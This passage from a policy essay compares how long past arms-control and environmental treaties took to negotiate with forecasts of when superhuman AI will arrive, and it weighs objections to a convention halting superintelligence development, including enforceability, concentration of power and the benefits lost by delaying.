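Protocols can follow a framework quickly or slowly. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two and a half years after its framework convention, whereas the climate convention of 1992 had no binding emission targets in force until 2005. To reduce the risk of a long wait, Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, suggest a broad framework that contains specific obligations from the start wherever states already agree. In January 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance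 2026* proposed that governments use the UN's dialogue on AI to agree on a similar instrument with annexes. In late 2026, the easiest obligations to include would probably be reporting serious incidents and testing models before release, since governments are already discussing both.

### How long a treaty takes

Any of these plans would have to take effect before superintelligence arrived. The table shows how long four earlier treaties took, and when an AI treaty would enter into force if talks began in January 2027 and went at the same pace.

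| Treaty | Talks on a text began | Text agreed | In force | Years | AI treaty at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 2.1 | February 2029 |
| Landmine ban | October 1996 | September 1997 | March 1999 | 2.4 | June 2029 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | June 1968 | March 1970 | 4.6 | August 2031 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | September 1992 | April 1997 | 17.1 | Early 2044 |

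The starting dates are partly a matter of judgement, and earlier ones would lengthen these timelines. Ireland first raised the spread of nuclear weapons at the UN in 1958, and counting from then, the Non-Proliferation Treaty took more than eleven years. Governments had been negotiating about ozone since 1982. The Council of Europe's AI convention also falls within this range. Talks began in spring 2022, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), and the treaty was still not in force at the start of 2026.

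On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, even a treaty that came as quickly as the Montreal Protocol would be more than a year too late.

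Such forecasts can change quickly. In August, the same group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported only slightly shorter timelines, and its most bullish member gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. On that view, the fastest treaties in the table might have been just in time. Even a government that doesn't accept the November forecast can see that waiting for it to be confirmed would use up the time for negotiating.

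The table also implies that a one-month pause is far too short if it is meant to last until a treaty is in force. At the Montreal Protocol's pace, the pause would have to last about 25 months. A six-month American lead would be gone long before then, so China would have to pause as well.

Governments have sometimes moved faster. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators in Moscow agreed in under two weeks to ban nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, and the treaty was in force by October. The three countries had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and they succeeded by leaving out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections for them. The Moscow talks suggest that a small group with a finished draft and a narrow aim can agree quickly. The proposal by Scher and colleagues has the first two, but a halt to superintelligence would need inspections,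 so negotiators could not narrow it in the same way.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a more gradual path. The United States and China would first track their own chips and promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels and tell each other about large training runs. Only after that would they negotiate limits. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage. The path is politically realistic, but if the November forecast is right, there is not enough time to complete these stages.

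### The case against any such convention

Sceptics can object that the agreement would be hard to enforce against a great power. As with other treaties, detecting a violation would not be enough to stop one, and attacking it could start a nuclear war. The legal basis for Protective Actions is also doubtful, since many lawyers think self-defence allows force only against an armed attack that has begun or is imminent, and states outside the agreement would not have consented to its rules. Scher and colleagues reply that governments would act against such a threat anyway, so it is safer to agree on limits in advance. That may be true of a small country's secret project, but the United States and China would keep to the agreement only as long as both governments feared superintelligence more than falling behind.

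A convention could also concentrate power. Two governments would control the world's advanced computing under the MIRI draft, one government would host and dominate MacAskill's convention, and the plan for a joint laboratory would put the most capable permitted AI in a single place. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. This is a good answer if superintelligence is close and its makers can control it. It is less reassuring to someone who thinks superintelligence is far off, because the MIRI draft has no end date and only the two governments could lift its restrictions. If the agreement expired automatically after, say, ten years, they would have to justify renewing it, but a rival could also prepare for the expiry date.

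Then there are the benefits forgone, including medicines that better AI might discover. Suppose, as an extreme case, that superintelligence would prevent every one of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year. Delaying it by a year would then cost 60 million lives. Set against the deaths of all 8 billion people now alive, the delay would save more lives than it cost if it cut the risk of extinction by more than

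60 million / 8 billion = 0.75%

A ten-year halt would have to cut the risk of extinction by 7.5 percentage points. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% risk justifies a halt, but on these assumptions a halt that long would have to remove most of that risk. If AI would prevent only a million deaths a year, a ten-year halt would need to cut the risk by only about 0.13 points. Counting future generations would make the required reduction smaller still.

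The case for a halt depends on how much it would reduce the risk, which can be much less than the risk itself. A halt that drove the work into secret military laboratories might even increase the risk. Scher and colleagues would keep today's models available and allow exceptions for narrow uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, so that a halt would sacrifice fewer of AI's benefits. Another note in Forethought's series goes further and suggests limiting only the most dangerous abilities, especially AI's capacity to do AI research, while encouraging uses such as forecasting. Its author is unsure whether developers can separate the dangerous abilities from the useful ones.
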